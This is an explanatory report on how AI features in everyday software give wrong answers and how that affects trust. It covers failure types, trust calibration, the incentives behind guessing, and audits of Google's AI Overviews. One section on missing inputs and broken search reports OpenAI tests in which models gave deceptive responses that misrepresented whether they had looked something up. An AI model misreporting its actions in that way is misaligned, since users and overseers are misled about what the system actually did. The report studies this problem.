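# Unreliable AI features in everyday software and their effect on public trust

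## AI features, their failures, and what trust means

An AI feature is a software function whose output comes from a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in large amounts of data rather than hand-written rules. Examples include the summary above the links on a search page, the suggested reply in an email app, the digest of notifications on a phone and the button in a word processor that drafts a paragraph. Many recent AI features run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Ordinary software has always had faults, but people can usually see them because the program crashes or shows an error message. A language model can produce a wrong answer in the same fluent prose as a right one, so the reader has to decide how far to believe it.

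### Built-in features and chatbots

People who open a chatbot such as ChatGPT know that a machine will write the answer, but people who look up a pharmacy's opening hours on Google have only chosen to search. In July 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced two billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes for the search page. The Star's *Google is reaping rewards of its unfair AI advantage* (2025), a column from Bloomberg, objected to the word "users" because nobody consciously uses the summaries, which simply appear when people search. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* gives a higher figure of over 2.5 billion.

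Companies often turn on AI features without waiting for users to choose them. Apple did so in January 2025, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia 15.3 and iOS 18.3 Enable Apple Intelligence Automatically* (2025), which cited the company's release notes. Until then, iPhone owners had to turn on Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI functions, themselves. From iOS 18.3 it came on automatically on compatible phones, and anyone who did not want it had to turn it off in the settings. Microsoft says Copilot, the AI assistant in its office programs, is always on by default in the web version of Word, though home subscribers can turn it off in the desktop version. Microsoft offers no switch to turn it off in Notepad or Paint.

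Google Search users have less choice. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, describes the summaries as a core part of Search that users cannot turn off. It directs people who want plain links to a "Web" filter, which they can select only after searching. On 3 November 2026, CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* reported that schools declining to enable Google's AI tools for their students would also lose access to the search engine. Days later, Tangermann (2026) complained in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* that ordinary users still could not turn the summaries off.

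Some apps may use AI without telling users, for example to sharpen faces in photos or rank products in a shop. Kraishan (2026), in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, collected 1.48 million reviews of 422 mobile apps and found that 47.4% of the apps had AI features, while only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. Kraishan takes the gap as a sign that users often don't notice AI. That is plausible, but one percentage counts apps and the other counts reviews, and a reviewer complaining about a login screen may still know that the app contains a chatbot.

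The name on the product also matters. A summary on Google's results page or a draft in Word appears under a name people have known for decades, in a place where they are used to finding something dependable, whereas a chatbot from an unknown company starts without a reputation.

### Kinds of failure

Reliability is how consistently a feature does what it should under the conditions in which people use it. A feature that does well on tidy test questions may do worse on the half-typed searches and forwarded email threads that people give it. Hallucination, a narrower idea, is plausible output from an AI model that is false or not supported by the material supplied to the model.

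Most everyday failures fit one of the seven types below. The examples of a false statement, an invented detail and inconsistent answers come from app-store reviews from 2022 to 2024 that Massenon, Gambo and colleagues analysed in *My AI is Lying to Me*. The other four examples are hypothetical.

| Failure | Everyday example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A travel guide app gives Paris as the capital of England | Yes |
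| Invented source or detail | A recipe app lists a spice called "solar-salt", which does not exist | Yes |
| Distortion in a summary | An email reads "not approved before Thursday"; the summary reads "approved Thursday" | Yes |
| Omission | The summary of a long email leaves out the deadline | No |
| Inconsistent answers to the same question | An app puts an event on Saturday, and later on Tuesday | At least one of the two answers, since both cannot be true |
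| Failure at a simple task that older software handled | A voice assistant responds to "set a timer for ten minutes" with advice about timers | No |
| Change for the worse after an update | A photo search that found receipts last month now finds none | Not in itself |

Some of these boundaries need care. A summary can be true and still count as a hallucination. If an email doesn't name a room for a meeting and the summary puts it in Room 4, the model has added something the email does not support, even if the meeting turns out to be in Room 4. With an omission, every sentence in the summary may be accurate and pass a fact-check, but the reader misses the deadline because the summary left it out. The timer example would change category if the assistant displayed a confirmation for a timer that was not running, because the confirmation would be a false statement. A change for the worse can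 consist of any of the other failures, but it can only be seen by comparing the feature at two dates, so someone who installed the app last week has no way to notice it.

Massenon and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly. Their seven types cover an app stuck repeating "hello", a work assistant that slipped into slang and emojis, and an avatar with three hands. Under the narrower definition, the repeated "hello" is a malfunction, since nobody would mistake it for an answer, and the slang is a lapse of tone that contains no false claim. The avatar is harder to classify because, if the user supplied a photograph, the third hand is unsupported by it, but it is unclear whether the hand is plausible.

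The same app will have a higher hallucination rate under the broad definition than under the narrow one, so rates from different researchers may not be comparable. A feature with a low rate under the narrow definition can still be unreliable, because that definition leaves out failures like the missed deadline and the timer that never started.

### Trust and reliance

A user's trust in a feature is separate from the feature's reliability. The most useful account of how the two relate, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), is older than any of these products. It reviews research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. In one case, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew stepping in, then ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automatic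 controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call the first mistake misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and the second disuse, which is rejecting it when it could help. Both terms come from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley.

In plain terms, trust is a person's willingness to depend on a feature, product or company that might fail them. This is close to a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See describe as the most widely used. Lee and See instead define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They call it an attitude because they adopt a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence,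 trust comes before intentions, and reliance is the behaviour at the end. A person relies on a feature when they act on its output, whatever they say about trusting it.

Trust influences whether people rely on a machine but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others who find switching it on more trouble than it is worth. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, separately from trust.

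People also rely on things they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering problems by humans and by AI. The students had a low opinion of AI's accuracy but used it heavily. One called it "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another knew that AI makes mistakes but liked being able to ask questions in private without being judged, and admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". The students trusted human teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent.

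Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Eight interviews are too few to establish this, particularly as the students described their own habits and nobody observed them. The interviews do show that some students rely on chatbots they don't highly trust, and why a sensible person might do so. These students chose to open a chatbot, but people may rely on a built-in feature simply because it is in front of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure the two, observes that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Someone whose train leaves in four minutes is close to that position when an AI summary fills the top of their phone screen.

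Over-reliance is acting on output that is wrong and that a reasonable check would have caught. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also treats it as an action rather than a feeling, and adds that it is typically unintentional. A visitor who arrives at a closed museum because a search summary gave the summer hours has over-relied on the summary if the museum's own page, one tap further down, had the right hours, but not if that page was wrong too. How much checking is reasonable depends on what is at stake, and companies' advice about checking conflicts with their marketing. Google presents AI Overviews as a way to take the work out of searching, but on the same page tells people always to check important information in more than one place.

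### Calibrated trust

If misuse and disuse are both mistakes, the aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the feature is for the task at hand. More trust is therefore not always better. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Above it is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. A company that persuades people to trust a poor feature moves them toward overtrust, even if satisfaction scores are high.

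A user's trust in an AI assistant can be right on average but wrong for each of its functions. Suppose an assistant in an office program gets 98 of 100 spelling corrections right but only 70 of 100 sums, and a user trusts it equally for both, at some level in between. That user wastes time rechecking the spelling and lets wrong totals through. The user's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning that it doesn't follow the capability of each function. They also describe temporal specificity, which is trust that keeps up as capability changes from one moment to the next. Updates make this difficult because they can change how well a feature works without changing how it looks.

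Calibration is hard to measure because it depends on both how much people trust a system and how good the system is, and a questionnaire captures only the trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of what happens when lay users learn about a model's limitations, notes that much research still measures trust with a single overall self-report. A score of five out of seven doesn't show whether five is too high. Other researchers count how often people follow the AI's advice, but *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that they have linked this count to both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different ideas. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* adds that a person who accepts a suggestion may already have agreed with it. A more informative experiment varies how good the system is and records whether people's reliance rises and falls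 with it.

### Trust in what?

People can trust a single output, the feature that produced it, the company behind the feature, or AI in general. A woman checking a pharmacy's hours might believe the search summary she sees, consider such summaries unreliable on the whole, trust Google with fifteen years of her email, and tell a pollster that she does not trust AI. These views are compatible, but a researcher who asked about only one of them would record her simply as trusting or distrusting.

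Lee and See call the thing a person trusts the focus of trust, which can range from an institution to one mode of one automatic controller. They cite Couch and Jones, who found no reliable relationship between people's general trust and their trust in particular others. They also cite Tan and Tan, who found that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether they feel it supports them and treats them justly. Because these findings are about people trusting people, they are only a reason for caution about AI surveys.

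The grounds for trust probably differ between the four as well. Lee and See sort them into performance (what the machine does, including how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it). Someone judging an answer or a feature can rely largely on performance, but someone judging a company also considers purpose. When Google tied schools' access to Search to its AI tools, critics including New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused it of trying to pressure schools into using AI, CBS News reported. That complaint doesn't depend on whether the AI summaries are accurate.

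People can also transfer trust from one thing to another. According to Lee and See, people's initial trust in something new comes from past experience in similar situations, and sometimes only from gossip. Readers may therefore trust an AI summary at the top of Google's results because the links below it have been reliable in the past, before they have checked any of the summary's answers.

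## How an AI feature comes to give a false answer

Suppose someone types "mill road pharmacy open monday" into a search page, and the coming Monday is a public holiday. A typical AI feature goes through about six steps to turn that query into the summary on the screen. The answer can go wrong at any step, and this table shows hypothetical failures.

| Step | What the software does | How the answer can go wrong |
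|---|---|---|
| Input | Takes in the words and any photo or file | The query arrives without the user's location |
| Retrieval | Searches for pages that may hold the answer | The search finds another branch, or last year's hours |
| Prompt | Combines instructions, the query and extracts from the pages into one text for the model | The extract stops just before the line about public holidays |
| Model | Writes an answer | No extract gives holiday hours, and the model supplies some anyway |
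| Checks | Compares the answer with the pages | "Open 9 to 5" passes, because the page gives those hours for ordinary Mondays |
| Display | Shortens the answer and adds links | "Usually open on Mondays" becomes "Open Monday" |

Simpler features skip some steps. A phone's notification digest has nothing to retrieve, for instance, because the notifications are already on the phone.

### Input that never reaches the model

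A language model can write a fluent answer even when it hasn't received the material it needs. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay published by Hetzscholdt (2026), lists ways a document can go missing without warning. A scanned PDF may contain only an image of the text, the software may cut off a long file at a length limit, and a link may lead to a login page. The AI model Claude wrote the essay, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence.

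OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a document that reports the model's safety tests, describes a direct test of how models handle missing images. The company removed every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and counted how often its models answered as if the chart were there. The older model o3 did so 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering. But OpenAI had trained the newer model on similar cases, removing content from requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The 9% rate may not hold for failures that look less like the training, such as a scan in which only the second page is blank.

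Results for later models were mixed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 at first seemed more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI found that part of the cause was the wording of the questions. Some demanded only an integer, and the model followed that instruction, which left it no way to report that there was no image. The same conflict could easily arise in a product, because developers often need output in a fixed format, for example to fill a cell in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no missing-image test among its baseline evaluations, but it reports that in health conversations GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2, and that it was weaker at asking when information might be missing.

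Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the model received the image. The Decoder reported on an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-5.1 questions about images without supplying the images. The model scored higher when the prompt gave no hint that the images were missing than when the researchers told it to guess. The text of a question can evidently reveal much of the answer, so a user who tests a photo feature with a few easy questions may trust it too much.

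An AI feature sometimes gives a false answer because the software passes on only part of the input. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a test that asked chatbots for the place, date and photographer of news photos. Most models appeared to describe the photo in words and then search for those words, whereas an ordinary reverse image search compares colours, shapes and textures. A phrase like "crowd outside a grey building" fits thousands of photos. Only 14 of 280 answers had all three details correct.

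The user's wording can also make an error more likely. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that training models to be helpful also gives them a systematic tendency to agree with users, so "the pharmacy is open on Monday, right?" is a riskier question than "when is the pharmacy open?" *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* distinguishes hallucinations induced by the prompt from those that come from the model. The two are hard to separate in practice. In the integer case, the prompt required a number, but a better model would have refused to supply one.

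### Retrieved pages and citations

A model that cannot search has only its training data. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that this data contains outdated information and ends at a fixed date, so the model may give the hours a pharmacy kept two years ago. Grounding, which ties an answer to retrieved or supplied documents, helps with this. According to OpenAI figures that Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* quotes from Nature, GPT-5 got 0.8% of claims wrong in long answers about people or places when it had web access and 1.4% when it did not.

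Retrieval introduces its own errors, though. The pharmacy may have changed its hours without updating its website, or a directory may have copied the old hours and never updated them. If the model accurately repeats what such a page says, the answer is false, but checking it against the page won't reveal the error. Searching more widely doesn't always help, because five directories that copied the same old page will all list the same wrong hours.

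An answer's citations can also be wrong. A link beneath an answer may lead to a page about the right pharmacy that never mentions holidays. The model may also take the opening time from one page and the closing time from another, so that neither page supports the whole sentence. In both cases, readers can't see the problem without opening the link. When a model cites without searching, the cited work may not exist. In the report that Human Progress quotes, GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong.

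A search can also fail outright. OpenAI tested this by giving its models questions that required web browsing while the browsing tool was broken. It classed a response as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model did or how it reasoned, regardless of intent. o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking 11% of the time. Such a response can leave the user believing that the model looked something up when it did not.

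### Why the model guesses

In the missing-image and broken-search tests, the model could always have responded correctly by reporting the problem. Declining to answer when unsure is called abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why models so often guess instead. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

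The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give better answers.

For pretraining, the argument compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half of them false ones picked at random, and label each as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a cutoff, the label is "valid"; otherwise it is "invalid". The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

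error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of false ones, so V/E is tiny when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

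A birthday shows how the formula works. If the date isn't in the training data and the model has to name one, the best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore labels the true date "invalid" along with all the others. True statements make up half of the statements being sorted, so its sorting error is one half. The formula doubles that and subtracts 1/364, which gives a writing error of at least 99.7%. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

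The proof holds even if the training data contains no errors, so a model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones. Training on false web pages makes the problem worse.

Most facts appear in the training data but are not repeated throughout it. Kalai and colleagues, building on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), also give a result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimator by Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings this year were of species seen only once, many species are probably still unseen, and about a fifth of the next sightings will be of new ones. Similarly, the facts that appear once in the training data indicate how many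 never appear.

This minimum is approximate because the exact theorem subtracts some correction terms. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, they lower the minimum by two percentage points, to 18%. With one million examples, it falls below 8%.

One reason for caution about these results is that the theorem on one-off facts assumes every possible answer is equally likely before training. That assumption suits birthdays much better than shop hours, since few pharmacies open at 3 a.m. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that adds new lower bounds on hallucination, discusses a similar assumption behind the 2023 result and a looser version that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others by up to a fixed factor.

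The one-off explanation is harder to apply to book and article references. Authors list their work on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the argument published in Nature. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They explain errors in letter counting similarly. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, because models process text in chunks of several letters. A reasoning model that spelled the word out counted correctly.

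The bound also applies only to calibrated models that have only been pretrained. A program that used a list of stored answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle make a model more like this program, so the second part of the argument is about why it hasn't fully done so.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit at best. On a right-or-wrong test, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better policy however unsure the model is.

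A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −3. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is above zero only when p is above 0.75. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering. At 60% it loses 0.6, and it should abstain. To set the threshold at any level t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t), so a penalty of 1 sets it at 50% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. That is a slip, since its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

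The way a test is scored can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. But if a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and an abstention scored zero, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56, both worse than the zero a model would get for answering nothing.

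In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues added an experiment that ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first as usual and then with a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. The other three models' accuracy fell by between 3 and 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, although it improved all four models' scores when a point was deducted for each wrong answer.

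The researchers also told the models the scoring rule in advance. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than leaving every question blank.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize caution. It is weaker evidence that they are why products still hallucinate, because the experiment did not train any model under a different scoring rule. Companies do sometimes accept lower accuracy in exchange for more caution. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be. Someone searching for a pharmacy, for example, does not specify a penalty for wrong answers. Their scheme also has no place for a hedged answer such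 as "probably open, but check for the holiday", which may be the most useful one.

Better search wouldn't remove the incentive to guess either. Some questions have no answer on the web, and a test that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards guessing on them.

### Checks, short summaries and small models

Once the model has written an answer, the software may check it before showing it to anyone. Asking the model twice, as in the Nature experiment, works well for birthdays because its guesses differ. It helps much less when the answer comes from an outdated page, because the same page goes into the prompt both times and the model gives the same wrong hours.

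A second model can also do the checking, but it makes mistakes too. OpenAI used a model with web access to grade the factual claims in ChatGPT's answers, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of them. In the remaining cases, either the model or the reviewer was wrong, and when OpenAI's staff went through the disagreements, they found that the model tended to have caught more of the real errors. OpenAI used this grader for testing, but a check inside a product has to cost less and run faster.

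An AI feature can also introduce an error when it shortens text to fit on the screen. In December 2024 Apple's notification summaries turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", when Mangione was in fact the suspect in the shooting of someone else. *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) describes a second case, in which the same feature reduced a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". The second summary was false because it left out the word "warrant". Headlines are already short, so nearly every word matters, whereas a summary of a ten-page report can leave out far more without becoming false.

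Willison understood that the summaries came from a model running on the phone with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A language model this small can run on a phone without sending a person's messages to a company's servers, but it has less room to store facts and distinctions. The theory of Kalai and colleagues is broadly consistent with this, because it holds that a model that cannot represent a distinction well will make errors on it however good its training data is. The Apple cases don't show how much the model's size contributed, because nobody in Willison's account gave the same headlines to a larger model and the task would be delicate for any summariser.

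### How errors compound

An AI feature that works in several steps can be noticeably less reliable than any one of them. Suppose a feature has four steps, each right 97% of the time, and its answer is right only when all four are. The chance of a right answer is then 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 89%, so the user gets a wrong answer about 11% of the time. With six steps, the feature would be right about 83% of the time.

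The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently, so that a failure at one does not change the chance of a failure at another. Real failures, however, often cluster. An obscure village pharmacy is harder to find, has fewer up-to-date pages and is less likely to be in the training data, so the same query may cause the retrieval, the model and the check all to fail. The feature would be right 97% of the time if the four steps always failed on the same queries, and 88% of the time if no two steps ever failed on the same query. Assuming independence gives a result close to the lower figure, which is the worst case.

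That holds only if 97% is each step's success rate inside the feature. Developers may instead test each step separately on clean input, for example by giving the model the correct page and seeing whether it answers correctly. In the finished feature the model sometimes gets the wrong page, and then its success rate may be close to zero. If each 97% is a step's success rate when every earlier step has gone right, multiplying the rates gives the exact probability that every step goes right, even if the steps aren't independent. But a later step can also correct an earlier mistake, as when a check catches an invented closing time, and the feature then does better than the product suggests. Finding out how often the feature is right requires testing the whole feature with the sort of queries that people actually type.

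## How often deployed features are wrong

Google warns users that its AI Overviews may contain mistakes, but does not say how many do. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz quotes computer scientist David Bader, who complains that the company has released no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. To measure accuracy, outsiders therefore have to enter questions as a user would and check the answers.

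### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

Oumi, a start-up that builds AI models, ran such a test for The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. The test used the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, which OpenAI and Kalai and colleagues had used to compare models. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, expanded the Overview, and copied its text and the passages it linked to. GPT-5 then compared the answer with SimpleQA's reference answer, and HallOumi++, Oumi's model for detecting hallucinations, checked every claim in the Overview against the linked passages.

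Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct Overviews rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct Overviews that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

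Out of every 100 Overviews in February, about 9 gave a wrong answer, 52 gave the right answer but included something the links didn't support, and 39 were right and fully supported. Based on the October percentages, about 54 out of 100 were right and fully supported that month. Readers were more likely to get the right answer in February than in October, but less likely to be able to confirm the rest of the Overview from its links.

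The 91% figure measures only whether an Overview answered the question correctly. An Overview that gave the right opening year for a museum and then a false detail about its founder would still count as correct. Oumi also scored only Overviews whose links all led to an exact passage its software could find, and it is unclear whether these are more or less accurate than the rest.

Some errors occurred even when Google had found the right page. One Overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated that there was no record of his induction. In another case, the sources conflicted with one another. The Overview cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page, and gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened instead of 1986.

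### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected to errors in SimpleQA, to the use of one AI to grade another, and to the choice of questions.

Errors in SimpleQA probably make Overviews look less accurate than they are, because a correct Overview is usually marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own fact-checked set with about a quarter as many questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. A three-point difference is small for a model that gets 70% right, but it is a third of a 9% error rate. The improvement between the two rounds is more reliable, since Oumi used the same reference answers both times.

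The complaint about AI grading matters little for the 91%, because checking whether an answer matches "1986" is easy. It matters more for the 56%, because deciding whether a page supports a sentence takes judgement, and Oumi describes a hand check of only 25 accurate Overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier, public version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements. HallOumi and the coders disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the coders found support that HallOumi had missed. HallOumi++ may be better, but if it has the same bias, the true figure is below 56%.

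Oumi also compared claims with the linked passages only, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page would have failed. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used the full text of the cited pages and found 11.0% of 98,020 claims unsupported, compared with a third of claims in Oumi's test. The two studies used different questions, so checking the full pages may not explain the whole gap. Most of the unsupported claims were not mentioned on the cited pages. The pages contradicted only 2.7% of claims, including one that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the source explained that it would loop around without entering orbit.

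The 11% and 56% figures could both be right. Oumi counted an Overview as unsupported if a single claim failed, and the Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained 13 claims on average. If 11% of claims were unsupported and they were scattered at random, 78% of Overviews would contain at least one. Unsupported claims probably cluster, which would lower that share, but more than half is still plausible.

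Google's strongest objection is to the choice of questions. OpenAI's trainers kept a question for SimpleQA only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had hallucinated on it, which makes the set harder than a random sample of trivia. Popular Science's *Study* reports that a Google spokesperson told the Times that most of the published examples were "unrealistic searches". Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the point about representativeness was "somewhat valid".

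But SimpleQA is also easier than real searching in some ways. Every question is a complete sentence with one indisputable answer. The answer also can't change over time, which rules out questions about the pharmacy's holiday hours. The error rate on ordinary searches could therefore be lower or higher than 9%. Google could measure it by checking the answers to a random sample of the searches it receives.

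### The claim of tens of millions of errors an hour

According to a New York Times extract reprinted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, Google handles more than five trillion searches a year and so gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would produce about 51 million wrong answers. This assumes that every search shows an Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

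*Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) estimates that Overviews give 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour, but it wrongly assumes that 50% of searches produce an Overview. Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 9.5% for the others.

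The table shows how much the count depends on both assumptions. The 3% column is hypothetical, since nobody has published the error rate for ordinary searches.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong answers an hour at a 9% error rate | At a 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (implied by the Times) | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% (Chandler's assumption) | 26 million | 9 million |
| 13.7% (trending searches) | 7 million | 2.3 million |

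Trending searches are not typical either, because about half the sample was about sports. "Millions an hour" is a reasonable guess, but "tens of millions" depends on assumptions near the top of the table. All these figures count Overviews that Google displayed, whether or not anyone read or believed them.

### The error rate of ordinary search

An error rate of 9% means little without a comparison to how people would have done with plain links, which Oumi did not test. A page of links is hard to score because it lists ten sources and the reader chooses among them.

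Reporters at NPR, the US public radio network, compared six chatbots with four search engines for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Working with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, they took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to the chatbots and search engines in July 2026. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood, and an AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all.

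The chatbots failed less often than the search results, while the AI summaries on search pages failed more often. Google's Overviews debunked the false story most of the time, but the summaries on Microsoft's Bing usually didn't. Google objected that many of the failed responses contained useful context and links, and that such searches are rare. With 30 questions, one answer shifts a product's score by more than three percentage points, so small differences between products aren't meaningful. The scoring also favoured ordinary search, because a page passed if it had one sound link, even if a reader might have clicked on another.

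Evidence on the quality of the sources is mixed. Xu and colleagues gave the sites cited in Overviews an average credibility score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sites on the same results pages 0.61. Agnoli and colleagues found that, for health questions, the pages cited in Overviews did worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria. A more direct experiment would give two groups of people the same questions, hide the Overviews from one group, and mark both groups' answers.

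### Health questions

Agnoli and colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests in September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians list what a good answer should include and avoid. Google showed Overviews for 96.4% of the questions. After correcting for HallOumi's mistakes, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

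GPT-4.1 then graded the Overviews against the physicians' lists. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. An Overview could lose points by leaving out a caution about uncertain evidence, so the accuracy score does not mean that 46% of the answers were false. More worryingly, on questions where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews contained it.

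In health answers, a missing warning can do as much damage as a false statement. Agnoli and colleagues cite a similar result from *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which audited answers about baby care and pregnancy and found that the vast majority of Overviews left out basic medical safeguards. Agnoli and colleagues also found that 17.6% of Overviews on high-risk questions had no citations, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

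HealthBench questions have a median length of 31 words, much longer than a typical search, and OpenAI designed them for chatbot conversations. The scores probably understate how well Overviews handle short searches like "ibuprofen max dose". The scores are more relevant to people who type out their symptoms in full.

### News

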